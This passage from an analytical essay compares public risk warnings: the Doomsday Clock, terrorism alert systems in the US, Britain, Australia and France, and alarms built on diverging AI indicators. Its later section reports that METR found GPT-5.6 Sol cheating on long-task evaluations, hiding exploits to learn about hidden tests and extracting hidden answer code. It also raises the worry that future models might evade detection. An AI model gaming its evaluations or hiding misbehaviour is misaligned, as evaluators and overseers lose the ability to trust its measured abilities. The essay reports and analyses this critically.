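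If the board judged each of its four areas (nuclear weapons, climate, biology and disruptive technologies) simply as better, worse or unchanged, there would be 81 possible combinations, but the hand can only move forward, move back or stay put. When it stays put, a reader can't tell whether little changed that year or a great success offset a great failure.

The board has the missing detail. Holz told Shapira that its members work in groups, which write papers on their own areas and present them to the others. In recent years, Holz said, the biologists have usually given the most terrifying presentation. The evidence within a single area can also conflict. For example, governments may promise to cut emissions while emissions keep rising. According to Kowatek, Raymond Pierrehumbert, a climate scientist who has helped set the clock, thinks continued emissions should move the hand towards midnight,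 but a colleague could reasonably give more weight to the promises.

AI is the clearest example of what the clock's single number leaves out. When Shapira said that the board had never explicitly acknowledged the risk of AI systems escaping human control, Holz replied that the board certainly discusses it and that it is one reason for the board's growing concern about AI, even if "we may not explicitly list it". He personally put the chance of catastrophe from uncontrollable AI by 2050 at 10 to 20 per cent, with large uncertainties. Two years earlier Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, had said that the organisation was not yet convinced that AI was an existential risk. An official working on AI would learn far more from these remarks, which were available only on a podcast, than from the clock's move from 89 to 85 seconds.

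Holz defended the silence by saying "We get one number", without much nuance or a distribution, so the message has to be clear. That is true of the clock face, but the accompanying statement runs to many paragraphs and could have addressed the matter in one more sentence.

### Numb or frightened

Some critics think the clock does harm. Tom Vaughan, in Scientific American's *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018), argued that the image implies a prediction whatever the Bulletin says, because clocks run forward to midnight. He thought it encouraged despair, which makes people less likely to fight for anything. He also suggested that it could add to the danger. Each announcement prompts many articles with mushroom clouds and missile parades, which make readers feel that their country is under threat, and a first strike then becomes easier for a government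 to justify.

Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, took the metaphor literally and observed that 90 seconds is enough time to hug your family but hardly enough to prevent anything. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (2026) raises almost the opposite worry, that appeals to nuclear fear stopped working around the time the Soviet Union collapsed and the arms control community failed to notice.

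The clock could terrify some readers and bore others, but these writers offer no measurements, and the lack of good studies of the clock's effects weakens their claims as much as the Bulletin's. Vaughan's route to war is the hardest to believe. It requires several steps, and he gives no example of a government that took any of them because of the clock. Daniel Zimmer, a Stanford researcher on existential risk, told Kelvey that the hand is in the right place, and that if people have grown numb to it, "that's on us". He may be right about who is to blame, but the clock is still a weak warning if people no longer pay attention to it.

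### If the clock is an act of warning

Many defenders accept most of the criticism but say it misunderstands the clock's purpose. An article in The Conversation (2024) agrees that the setting is subjective and imprecise, but calls the clock a metaphor, a symbol and, "for lack of a better term, a vibe". It recommends that anyone who wants to assess risks use the formal national risk assessments that some governments carry out. The climate scientist Michael Mann similarly calls the clock an imperfect metaphor but an important rhetorical device in Penn Today's *The Doomsday Clock reveals how close we are to total annihilation*.

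Treating the clock as a metaphor answers the charge of false precision, since metaphors don't need error bars. But it is hard to reconcile with the Bulletin's habit of moving the clock by one second or four. A metaphor also can't establish that the world is closer to destruction than ever before, as the Bulletin's leaders like to say. To support that claim, Holz needs the evidence in the Bulletin's statement, to which the clock adds only publicity.

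A more careful version of the reply can draw on *A Timely Prophet?* by the international relations scholar Juha Vuori (2010), which analyses the clock's resets as *securitization moves*. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures it would normally refuse. In this analysis, moving the hand toward midnight is an act, like sounding a siren, and moving it back is an attempt to reduce the audience's alarm. The symbol adds an emotional appeal to the scientists' reasoned written arguments.

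Vuori's analysis of the clock easily supports a defence of it, though Vuori does not set out to give one. People judge a siren by whether it got everyone out of the building, not by whether it is true. By the same reasoning, the clock should be judged by its effects, and complaints about undefined events and missing probabilities are beside the point.

A siren does imply that there is danger, however. A caretaker who sets one off without reason to believe there is a fire has done something wrong, even if the evacuation goes perfectly. Similarly, the move to 85 seconds was appropriate only if the board had reason to believe that the danger had grown. That belief can be mistaken, even if the move itself is an act rather than a statement.

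The defender could insist that only the clock's effects matter, but then the board should choose whichever time influences people most, regardless of what it believes about the danger. If it thought the danger had fallen slightly but expected a move to 80 seconds to midnight to help a treaty through the Senate, it would have to make that move. Readers who knew the board worked this way could no longer learn anything about the danger from the clock, so the defender would have given up the claim that the clock informs them.

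A defender can make the more modest claim that if the board sets the time sincerely, the reading is evidence of how worried a group of well-informed people are. Sandberg describes it similarly, as a measure of the "strong feeling of urgency" among the people who run it. That is worth knowing, just as it is worth knowing that several doctors are worried about the same patient. The board could also misjudge or misreport how worried its members are, and the Bulletin could let outsiders check this by publishing the setting each member chose before the discussion began.

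Defending the clock by its effects also replaces a claim that nobody can test with one that social scientists could test fairly cheaply, namely that a reset changes what people believe or do. Vuori's conclusion is not very encouraging, since he finds it hard to see how an image alone could bring about securitization if institutions had not already taken up the threat. If surveys before and after several resets found no change in beliefs or behaviour, anyone who had defended the clock by its effects would have to admit that it was failing.

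## Why did the US colour-coded terrorism alert fail, and what did other systems do differently?

There is very little data on the Doomsday Clock's effects. Terrorism alerts are better documented, because when a government raises a threat level, police forces change their shifts, cities pay overtime and pollsters ask voters what they think of it. The colour-coded scale that the United States used from 2002 to 2011 is the most useful case, since researchers studied it closely and hardly anyone defends it.

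### Five colours without definitions

In the months after 11 September 2001, American officials kept warning the public about further attacks, usually without details. The governor of California made a spurious claim about a plot to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge, and an FBI warning put 18,000 police agencies on high alert for more than two months. Gordon Johndroe, who had worked in the White House's new Office of Homeland Security, recalled in *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) that people had no baseline for telling whether the threat was greater this week than last week.

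On 12 March 2002, Tom Ridge, who ran the Office of Homeland Security, presented a public scale meant to provide the baseline. It had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The country started at yellow. John Fenzel, a White House Fellow, led the design with help from Mike Byrne, a former New York firefighter, according to Kirby (2013), in *A Critical Geography of the Homeland Security Advisory System (2002-2011)*.

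In 2007 Shapiro and Cohen, two political scientists at Stanford, published a detailed account of what went wrong. The presidential directive behind the scale defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity, but did not explain what made a risk "high" or "severe". A police chief who saw the level go to orange couldn't tell whether to prepare for a likely car bomb or an unlikely nuclear one. The American Psychological Association pointed this out within weeks and suggested rating probability and severity separately, so that yellow might mean a "low probability of a high-severity event". The government already had a better model in a January 2001 plan, which described in detail what intelligence would trigger each level of alert.

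The designers also postponed deciding what to do at each level. They expected federal agencies and local officials to spend the next twelve months working out their own measures, which the White House would then use to fine-tune the levels. The agencies had more urgent work and never wrote the plans, presumably because each thought the others would.

### When is it worth paying for guards?

Shapiro and Cohen argue that the central task of a terrorism alert is to get people to take protective measures that cost them money. The American federal government can't order states, cities or private firms to guard anything during an alert, so it has to persuade them. The publishers of AI clocks are in much the same position with the companies and ministries they hope to influence.

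Suppose guarding a chemical plant during an alert costs *c* and would prevent a loss of *L* if terrorists attacked. If the owner believes the chance of an attack on the plant is *p*, guarding it pays when

$$p \times L > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If the guards cost $1 million and the loss would be $2 billion, the owner should hire them when he believes the chance of that loss is above 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. His decision should depend on his estimate while the alert is in force, not on how much the alert has raised it. An alert that raises his estimate from 0.001 to 0.04 per cent has multiplied it by forty, but the estimate is still too low to justify hiring the guards.

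How far the estimate moves depends on how much he trusts the people who issue the alert. Shapiro and Cohen use Bayes's rule for this. If *A* is an attack somewhere in the country and *B* is an alert, then

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A)\,P(B \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(B \mid A) + P(\text{no } A)\,P(B \mid \text{no } A)}$$

The last term contains the false alarms. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack in any given month, and that the government would issue an alert before 80 per cent of attacks. An alert then raises his estimate to about 25 per cent if he believes the government also issues alerts in 5 per cent of the months without an attack, but only to about 4 per cent if he believes it does so in 40 per cent of them.

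That is still the chance of an attack anywhere. To get the chance for his own plant, the owner has to divide by the number of places that terrorists might choose, assuming they are equally likely to choose any of them:

| The alert covers | Few false alarms (5%) | Many false alarms (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 possible targets | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 possible targets | 0.025% | 0.004% |

These figures are invented, but they show why Shapiro and Cohen care so much about trust and precision. Only the top left figure is above 0.05 per cent, so the owner hires guards if a trusted government warns a hundred plants, but not if it warns a thousand or if he suspects that it raises the alarm too easily.

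The owner also compares the cost with his own loss, which may be much smaller than the total loss. If an explosion would cost him $200 million and his neighbours $1.8 billion, he should pay only when the chance is above 0.5 per cent, and all four figures are well below that. Shapiro and Cohen note that owners in this position have successfully opposed compulsory security rules in the past.

Trust also tends to fade by itself. Each time an alert ends with no attack and no arrests, people have reason to think false alarms are common, even if the extra guards scared the attackers off. After a hurricane warning, by contrast, everybody can see whether the hurricane came. The United States had raised its alert level to orange eight times by mid-2007, and none of those alerts ended because the police had broken up a terrorist cell. The government publicly linked only one of them, the August 2004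 alert, to later arrests, and there is no evidence that it led to them.

### What people did at orange

Shapiro and Cohen cite three surveys taken between March 2003 and January 2004. In the first, 73 per cent of people could name the current alert level. In the other two, 57 per cent thought the system gave useful information, and 9 per cent had changed anything in their daily routine because of an alert. The pollsters asked different people each time, so the answers cannot be compared person by person. Still, the surveys are strong evidence that most people noticed the warnings but few acted on them.

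The 9 per cent figure is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because officials often told people not to change anything. When the level rose over the holidays at the end of 2003, they advised the public to go ahead with visits and trips. Kenneth Allen, who ran the advocacy group Partnership for Public Warning, asked Congress why a credible and serious threat did not warrant any change in behaviour.

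Local officials, who had to act on the alerts, found them little more useful. The notice issued with the May 2003 orange alert listed nuclear power plants, dams, petrol stations, freight trains, bridges, tunnels, underground railways and banks as possible targets. Among other measures, it suggested that businesses consider a telephone with caller ID. In a survey for a congressional advisory panel that year, between 60 and 80 per cent of state and local organisations wanted more specific information about the type, place and time of a threat.

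State and local authorities responded much as the plant owner would. Phoenix police put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert in September 2002, but did nothing as drastic for later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert, then stopped doing so because it had no specific information. New Jersey's leaders had once threatened to close the state's borders in a red alert, but the state's security report for 2004–05 mentions the colour system only once, in passing.

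Ignoring an alert saved a lot of money. *The Current Threat Level* (Carafano and Zuckerman, 2010) cites estimates that each week at orange cost the federal government $1 billion, not including state and city spending. At that rate, the alert from 17 March to 16 April 2003 cost more than $4 billion.

In two large national exercises, in 2003 and 2005, agencies were still unsure what they or anyone else should do during a red alert. The officials who did make plans sometimes made odd ones. One state decided to guard its bankruptcy courts, on the theory that a red alert would hurt the economy, banks would foreclose on farms, and angry farmers would attack the courts. Another wanted to protect a remote railway junction that handled 90 per cent of its cattle. A major city planned to evacuate its people into a neighbouring state after a radioactive attack but hadn't told that state, which planned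 to close the highways during a red alert.

The alert level was almost always yellow or orange. It never fell below yellow, and it reached red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States. In 2009 an advisory council proposed removing two of the five colours. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security writer Bruce Schneier mocks the idea that the problem was too many levels. His criticism was fair, because removing unused colours would not have helped police chiefs find out what orange meant.

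Schneier compares the colour-coded alert with DEFCON, the US military's readiness scale, which also has five levels. Military units have specific things to do each time the DEFCON level changes. To the public, the colour system looked very similar, but most of the people who were supposed to respond to it had no such orders.

### Orange and the president

In late February 2003, the Bush administration lowered the level from orange to yellow, even though it was about to invade Iraq and expected the danger to grow. An unnamed official told the press that the administration wanted to be able to raise the level again once the war began without going to red, which would mean shutting public facilities and might cause a panic. The level went back to orange on 17 March. The Bulletin's board later faced a similar problem when its clock had few minutes left before midnight, and dealt with it by counting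 in seconds.

That was the first publicised case in which officials moved the level for reasons other than the threat. It made it easier to suspect that they also raised it to help the president. Politicians did stand to gain from alerts. The sociologist Robb Willer compared terror warnings with the weekly Gallup poll and found that President Bush's approval rating rose by about 3 points on average after the level went up. The effect of major warnings was nearly as large when he controlled for the economy and other events. Approval of Bush's handling of the economy also rose, although the warnings contained no economic news.

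By contrast, surveys taken nationally and in Michigan in the same years found that orange alerts made people worry more about another attack but did not change their approval of the president. There is more agreement about how the news media covered the alerts. A study by political scientists at Columbia University, reported by Mother Jones (2006), found that increases in the level always led the news on the three big television networks, while decreases got far less coverage.

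Experiments by the political scientists Merolla and Zechmeister also suggest that a sense of threat protects a leader from blame. When the terrorist threat seemed high, people blamed Bush less for failures such as the faulty intelligence on Iraq (Vanderbilt University, 2009).

None of this proves that anyone raised the level to win votes. The benefit to the president was a motive, but it would have existed even if every alert had been sincere. The best evidence of pressure comes from Ridge, who recalled in May 2005, after leaving office, that some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the level when his department saw too little reason for it. His memoirs revived the argument in 2009. Schneier treats it as common knowledge that the colours were used mainly for politics, which goes further than Ridge's remarks.

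The suspicion that politics influenced the alerts damaged the system whether or not it was fair, because people who held it expected more false alarms. In August 2004, Howard Dean, who had sought the Democratic presidential nomination earlier that year, said on CNN that nobody could know how much of the latest alert was real and how much was politics. That month, 40 per cent of Americans told pollsters that increases in the threat level were at least partly political.

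The Department of Homeland Security tried to repair the system in September 2003 by deciding to raise the level only on credible and detailed evidence of an imminent attack in the United States. Later alerts covered particular industries or cities. After suicide bombers attacked the London transport network on 7 July 2005, the department raised the level for American public transport, although Michael Chertoff, Ridge's successor, said that day that there was "no specific, credible information" about an imminent attack in the United States. A month later the department lowered the level because it had no information about a specific threat. It had also lacked such information when it raised the level, so it had broken its own criterion within two years of adopting it.

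### Fewer burglaries, better manuals

Shapiro and Cohen credit the system with one thing. By the mid-2000s, states, cities and federal agencies were gradually adopting the same terms in their emergency plans and writing more carefully about public warnings. An early draft of Washington State's plan, for example, made doubtful claims about the intelligence behind each colour, which officials removed before adopting the plan. A common vocabulary is useful in a country with thousands of police forces, even if they disagree about what to do.

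*Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (Klick and Tabarrok, 2005), a study of ordinary crime, provides the best evidence that an alert changed anything on the street. The two economists wanted to know whether more police mean less crime, which is hard to measure because cities with a lot of crime hire a lot of police. The alerts helped because they put more police on the streets of Washington, D.C., for reasons unrelated to local crime.

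The daily crime reports covered 506 days, from March 2002 to July 2003. The alert level rose to orange four times in that period, for 65 days altogether. The city averaged 110 crimes a day, and about seven fewer on orange days, a fall of 6.6 per cent. That amounts to about 475 fewer crimes over the 65 days.

Crime might have fallen during alerts because tourists stayed away, leaving thieves with fewer people to rob. Klick and Tabarrok tested this using midday ridership on the city's metro, since few commuters travel then. Ridership fell by less than 3 per cent on orange days, and accounting for it reduced the estimated drop in crime only to about six crimes a day. The district around the National Mall, which contains the White House and Congress, had 2.6 fewer crimes a day during alerts, a drop of about 15 per cent. The fall in the other districts was much smaller and could have been due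 to chance.

Two of the four alerts came shortly before and during the invasion of Iraq, when other things in the capital may also have changed. But extra police explain a fall in crime concentrated around the government buildings better than a general wartime mood does. The police said publicly that they increased patrols and switched on a camera system during alerts. Klick and Tabarrok were told unofficially that officers also went from three eight-hour shifts a day to two twelve-hour shifts, which would put 50 per cent more of them on the street. The department would neither confirm nor deny this.

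The study shows that the colour could change behaviour where an organisation had already decided what to do at orange and had the money to do it. Residents didn't need to understand the colour, or even know about it, for crime around the Mall to fall. The study covers only the first sixteen months, before many local officials gave up on the system, and it doesn't show that any alert prevented an attack.

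### The replacement that stayed silent

By 2010 even sympathetic commentators wanted a different system. Carafano and Zuckerman, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, recommended two alert levels instead of five, regional warnings instead of national ones, and advice people could use. They approved of how the department had handled a foiled plot against the Washington metro that autumn, when it left the alert colour unchanged and told the public how to prepare.

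In the last alert, the level for aviation went to orange in August 2006 and was still there in November 2010. For four years, travellers heard announcements that the current threat level was orange, from which they could have learned only that nobody had changed it. When a warning lapses on a set date, somebody at least has to decide whether it is still true.

In 2011 the Obama administration replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. The department would issue alerts only about specific, credible threats, and each alert would have an end date. On paper, this removed most of the faults critics had complained about.

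But Grossman found that the department had issued no alerts by May 2015, even when two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013. The design may not be at fault, since the department can't describe a plot it doesn't know about. It may also be better to issue no alerts than eight that lead nowhere. Grossman is harsher and concludes that neither system effectively protected or reassured the public.

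The old system produced too many false alarms. The new one produced none, but it also gave no warning before an actual attack. Any warning system has to trade false alarms against missed attacks, and the right balance depends on the kind of threat. Requiring specific intelligence suits a large plot with many members and a lot of telephone calls, but it works badly against a small one, such as the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon with pressure cookers. In December 2015 the Department of Homeland Security also began to issue bulletins about general trends, which didn't require evidence of a specific plot.

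### Britain puts a period on "highly likely"

The British government began publishing a national threat level in August 2006, so Shapiro and Cohen's description of Britain as a country that kept its threat levels from the public was already out of date when their article appeared.

The British levels describe only how likely an attack is, so they avoid the American system's confusion between a likely attack and a very harmful one. The police website defines the lower four levels without a time period, but the Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026) defines the current level, "severe", as meaning that an attack is highly likely in the next six months.

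A threat level with a stated period can turn out to be wrong. One half-year at "severe" without an attack would prove little, since even highly likely events sometimes don't happen. Several in a row would count against the analysts' assessment, unless the police had foiled plots, in which case the government could publish how many. Nobody could check orange this way, because it had no stated probability or period.

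The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the British level. It is part of MI5, the domestic security service, but makes its assessments independently (Elliott, *UK terror threat level raised to 'severe' after Golders Green attack*). In the United States, the attorney general was responsible for the level at first, and then the secretary of homeland security, both members of the president's cabinet. A British home secretary may also become more popular after an alert, but she doesn't choose the level, so voters have less reason to suspect her of raising it for that purpose. Without polls like the American ones, it is hard to say whether they do trust it more.

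Independence did not make the centre raise the level any sooner. It moved to "severe" on 30 April 2026, the day after two Jewish men were stabbed in Golders Green. The previous rise to "severe", in November 2021, followed the murder of the MP Sir David Amess and a bombing outside a Liverpool hospital. The centre had not been wrong either time, since "substantial" already means that an attack is likely, and the stabbing was only one of the reasons for the 2026 rise. But a synagogue that waited for the level to change before hiring a guard would have hired one only after the stabbing.

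The level also has no end date, as *Βρετανία* (2026), a guide to the British system in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, notes. It stays in place until the centre changes it, which took about three months in 2022. This time it has taken longer, and the level was still "severe" on 22 September, according to the banner above Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

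In April, the British government added £25 million to protect Jewish communities, bringing the year's total to £58 million, and promised more police patrols and plain-clothes officers. Ministers chose these measures because of the stabbing and a series of arson attacks, and could have done so at any threat level.

### Australia gets stuck at "probable"

Australia's domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, raised the national terrorism threat level from "possible" to "probable" in August 2024. The level was still "probable" on 14 December 2025, when gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people.

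Six months later Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, said in his annual speech that "'Probable' does not tell the full story", according to The Straits Times' *Australia's security environment degrading, spy chief warns*. He thought politically motivated violence was becoming more likely than the word "probable" suggests. But ASIO uses the next level, "expected", only when it has intelligence about a specific attack, and it had none.

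ASIO moves from "possible" to "probable" when it thinks an attack has become more likely, but moves to "expected" only when it has a particular kind of evidence. The three words therefore don't form a single scale of likelihood, though they appear to. Even if ASIO's analysts are sure that some unknown loner will attack somewhere this year, they can't raise the level to "expected" until they know something about him. Burgess worries most about loners. He said radicalised people were turning to simple attacks with little or no warning, and that even a "vast army" of counter-terrorism officers might not find someone who had been radicalised online.

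He also objected to the idea behind a single level. Xinhua's *Australia facing unprecedented number of terror threats* (2026) reports that he said in the speech it is "too simplistic" to assume there is one terrorist threat or one most likely kind. The agency was watching many threats at once, including online extremists and people working for foreign governments. A single threat level does not help an official decide whether to protect synagogues, electricity stations or politicians.

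ASIO got round this problem by circulating a written assessment in addition to its national threat level. In early December 2026 the level was still "probable", as it had been for more than two years. HeadTopics' *ASIO Warns of Heightened Terror Threat Ahead of Hanukkah and Bondi Anniversary* (2026) describes the assessment, which the agency had just circulated. ASIO warned of copycat attacks during Hanukkah and around the anniversary of the Bondi shooting, with Jewish communities as the main targets. It also warned that the report of a royal commission on antisemitism, due on 18 December, would probably increase the danger. Someone organising a memorial service in Sydney could plan around those dates. The national level would not have helped them, because it was the same for every event and had not changed all year.

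### France attaches orders to the level

Governments responded differently to the London bombings of July 2005. The United States raised its alert to orange for public transport without evidence of a threat at home. Australia, which had no specific intelligence either, did not change its level. France raised its level to red and sent more gendarmes to its railway stations.

France's security plan, Vigipirate, had four levels at the time, each with its own colour and list of measures, such as replacing litter bins with transparent bags or adding checks at government buildings. France has since reorganised the levels, but the prime minister's office still chooses a level in order to trigger the measures, and the public learns which ones are in force. Spain had a similar plan with three levels, the highest of which meant more passenger screening and stronger protection for critical infrastructure.

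French officials do not have to guess what red means. The government can send gendarmes to a station itself, so it doesn't need to persuade the station manager that an attack is likely enough to justify the expense. But tying any alert level to expensive measures makes it a poorer guide to the danger. A prime minister might keep it at red only for fear of withdrawing the soldiers a week before an attack.

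| System | What a step describes | Who chooses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2002–2011 | Probability and gravity of an attack, with no criteria | Attorney general, later the homeland security secretary | Up to each agency, state and firm |
| US, from 2011 | A particular credible threat, with an end date | Homeland security secretary | Depends on the threat |
| Britain | Likelihood of an attack | Analysts at a separate centre | Advice to be vigilant, other measures at ministers' discretion |
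| Australia | Likelihood, then specific intelligence | ASIO | Separate written assessments, more counter-terrorism resources in 2024 |
| France, 2005 | Which security plan is in force | Prime minister's office | Measures fixed in advance |

Not every issuer can use the French approach. The American government would have needed major new legislation to copy it, and a magazine or business school that publishes a clock has no authority over anyone. So Shapiro and Cohen looked for a way to get people to take prepared measures voluntarily.

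### A playbook that nobody wrote

They proposed that the government, the states and private firms negotiate a list of measures before any alert. Each colour on its own would trigger only cheap measures worth taking anyway, such as updating telephone lists. The government could then add specific measures for a particular region, such as doubling the guards at certain factories or escorting lorries carrying dangerous chemicals. The negotiators would also agree on how good the intelligence had to be before the government could ask for each measure, with a stricter standard for expensive ones.

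A firm could learn from the request itself how serious the evidence is. Suppose a factory owner has agreed to double his guards only if the government has, say, two independent sources for a plot in his region. When the request comes, he knows the government has those sources without seeing any of the evidence. This protects the government's sources and gives the owner a reason to believe the alert.

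This would also address a problem with telling everybody exactly what the threat is. If the government announces a plot against factories in Ohio, owners in Texas conclude that they are safe and send their guards home, and the attackers may strike there instead. The group that bombed Bali in 2002 had first planned to attack the American embassy in Jakarta, but chose easier targets after seeing how well protected the embassy was.

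The idea rests partly on research showing that people are more willing to go along with decisions by authorities they can't check if they think the procedure was fair. Owners who helped write the rules would have some grounds for thinking so. Nobody has tested whether this willingness would survive several alerts in which nothing happened. An agreed standard of evidence might slow the loss of trust, because owners could at least see that the government had kept its word, which the department failed to show in July 2005.

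Shapiro and Cohen admitted that the negotiations would be expensive and would reveal something about what triggers an alert. They suggested starting with the 46 urban areas that the government considered most at risk, and making participation a condition for federal security grants. The designers of the colour scale had wanted something similar in 2002, when they asked agencies and local governments to propose measures for each level. The grants matter because, under that earlier request, local governments would have had to pay for all the work and would have got nothing in return.

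## What does an alarm based on conflicting indicators ask of its reader?

An official who receives an alarm based on conflicting indicators has to find out why they conflict. She knows which indicators diverged, because whoever issues the alarm has to name them. A police chief who saw the American terrorism alert go from yellow to orange, by contrast, couldn't tell what had changed.

### Same average, different month

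Suppose a government office follows four AI indicators: scores on standard tests, the length of tasks the best models complete, the number of reported incidents, and the share of businesses that use AI. These have different units, so the office fits a trend to each one and records how many standard deviations this month's figure is above or below it. If test scores usually differ from their trend by about 3 points and are 6 points above it this month, the office records +2.

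These are four invented months:

| | Month A | Month B | Month C | Month D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Length of tasks completed | +0.5 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +3.0 |
| Reported incidents | +0.5 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Business adoption | +0.5 | −1.5 | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| **Average** | **+0.5** | **+0.5** | **+0.5** | **+3.0** |
| **Spread** | **0** | **1.8** | **1.8** | **0** |

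If the office published the average as a composite index, the minister would hear that nothing had changed between month A and month B. The spread, which is the standard deviation of the four values around their average, goes from 0 to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2 + 1.5^2 + (-1.5)^2 + (-2)^2}{4}} \approx 1.8$$

An office that watched the spread would rightly raise the alarm in month B, because models are doing far better than expected on tests and long tasks while incidents and adoption have dropped below their trends.

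Month C is the reverse of month B. The models are disappointing, but businesses are buying them anyway, and incidents are climbing. The average and spread are the same as in month B, so an office that published only the spread would issue the same alarm for both, although hardly anyone would want the same response. In month D the spread is zero, but all four indicators are far above trend, and it could easily be the most worrying month in the table.

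If every pair of indicators has had a correlation of 0.8, a month like B should practically never happen by chance. If the four indicators have been independent, a month at least this odd should happen about once in nine years. For AI, there is only a short record of how such indicators have moved together. Test designers replace their tests when models get too good at them, and the number of reported incidents depends on who is collecting reports that year.

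### Why month B might have happened

The models may have improved so fast that businesses haven't caught up. Fewer firms use them than the trend predicted, so fewer things go wrong. In that case the lull in incidents is temporary, and the official has some time to prepare safety rules and hire people who understand them before adoption recovers.

Or the tests may be at fault. If the questions leaked into the training data, or the models found a way to cheat on the long tasks, ability hasn't jumped. That would also explain the low adoption, because the new products would be about as good as last year's. In that case, she should pay for new tests and leave the rules alone.

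Alternatively, incidents may be happening that nobody reports, which would call for compulsory reporting soon. That alone doesn't explain the low adoption, but it could if employees were using AI without telling their employers, because a survey of firms would then miss much of the use and many of the accidents.

If the official commissions new tests when the real problem is unreported incidents, she will spend several months improving the tests while the incidents still go unreported. It makes sense to start with the check that can distinguish the explanations fastest. Running the models on questions they can't have seen might take days, and a sharp fall in scores would suggest that the tests are at fault. An anonymous survey of engineers about accidents their companies kept quiet would take longer. A ministry could do both, but someone has to know enough to think of them.

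### The four questions again

Of the four questions of policy legibility, a divergence alarm does best on what the issuer measured. She can look up all four series.

The baseline, which consists of the trends and past correlations, is harder to set than it looks because an analyst must choose how many months to include and what shape of trend to fit. An analyst who fits a straight line to accelerating test scores will find them above trend month after month, and may report a divergence that comes only from the choice of a straight line.

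To show how certain an alarm is, the issuer should state how many gaps he looked for. Four indicators make six pairs. If he checks every pair each month, and counts a gap as unusual when chance would produce it one month in a hundred, he should expect about 0.7 false alarms a year. With ten indicators, which make 45 pairs, he should expect more than five. At that rate, he would issue more false alarms in about eighteen months than the eight orange alerts Americans received between 2002 and mid-2007.

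The alarm is least useful for deciding what to do. The spread among the indicators doesn't show the direction or size of the danger, so a minister can't use it to decide whether to spend a thousand pounds or a billion.

### Eleven hours or 270

Two cases from 2026 show this with real measurements. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR usually measures a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a skilled person would need for the task, not how long the model can keep running.

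Sol cheated. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software, so it had to decide how to count these attempts:

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval |
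|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

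Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four attempts at cheating. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the testers discard those four attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent, so it changes a lot depending on the rule. All three rules would give the same time horizon for a model that never cheated, so the gap between the estimates roughly measures how much the cheating matters, which no single estimate can show.

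METR considers none of them a robust measurement, but it still reached a conclusion by looking elsewhere. From other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI, it believes that Sol is not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. An official could honestly be given this sentence:

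> GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR can't reliably measure how long a task the model can handle, but other evidence suggests it is not far ahead of its rivals.

The sentence contains no number of hours. A minister who quoted 11 or 270 hours in parliament would be citing a figure that METR disowns. She could still ask OpenAI what it is doing about the cheating.

METR's reasoning also suggests that agreement between indicators should not be treated as an all-clear. METR is partly reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. The three scoring rules would then give similar results again, and an alarm based on the gap between them would no longer sound.

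### Claude's quarter of the work

In the other case, Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least did large pieces under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

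Yet Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration of its progress at less than a factor of 2, which is a threshold in the company's safety policy. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy counts the pace as doubled when one year brings progress that would take two years without significant help from AI. The policy also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up and that the trend look likely to bring still faster progress. In its safety document for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, Anthropic had also judged that the model did not cross the threshold.

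Claude's share of the work had grown more than 26-fold in six months, while the rate of progress had less than doubled. Both figures could be correct, because a share of the work is different from a rate of progress, and the quarter of the work that Claude did may have been the easiest. A reader who missed this distinction might suspect that one of the figures was wrong.

A later figure makes this clearer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the company's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive with it as without AI. Suppose they were right about a fraction *s* of the time it takes to produce a better model, while everything else, such as waiting for a training run, took as long as before. The whole process would then be faster by a factor of

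$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + \frac{s}{12}}$$

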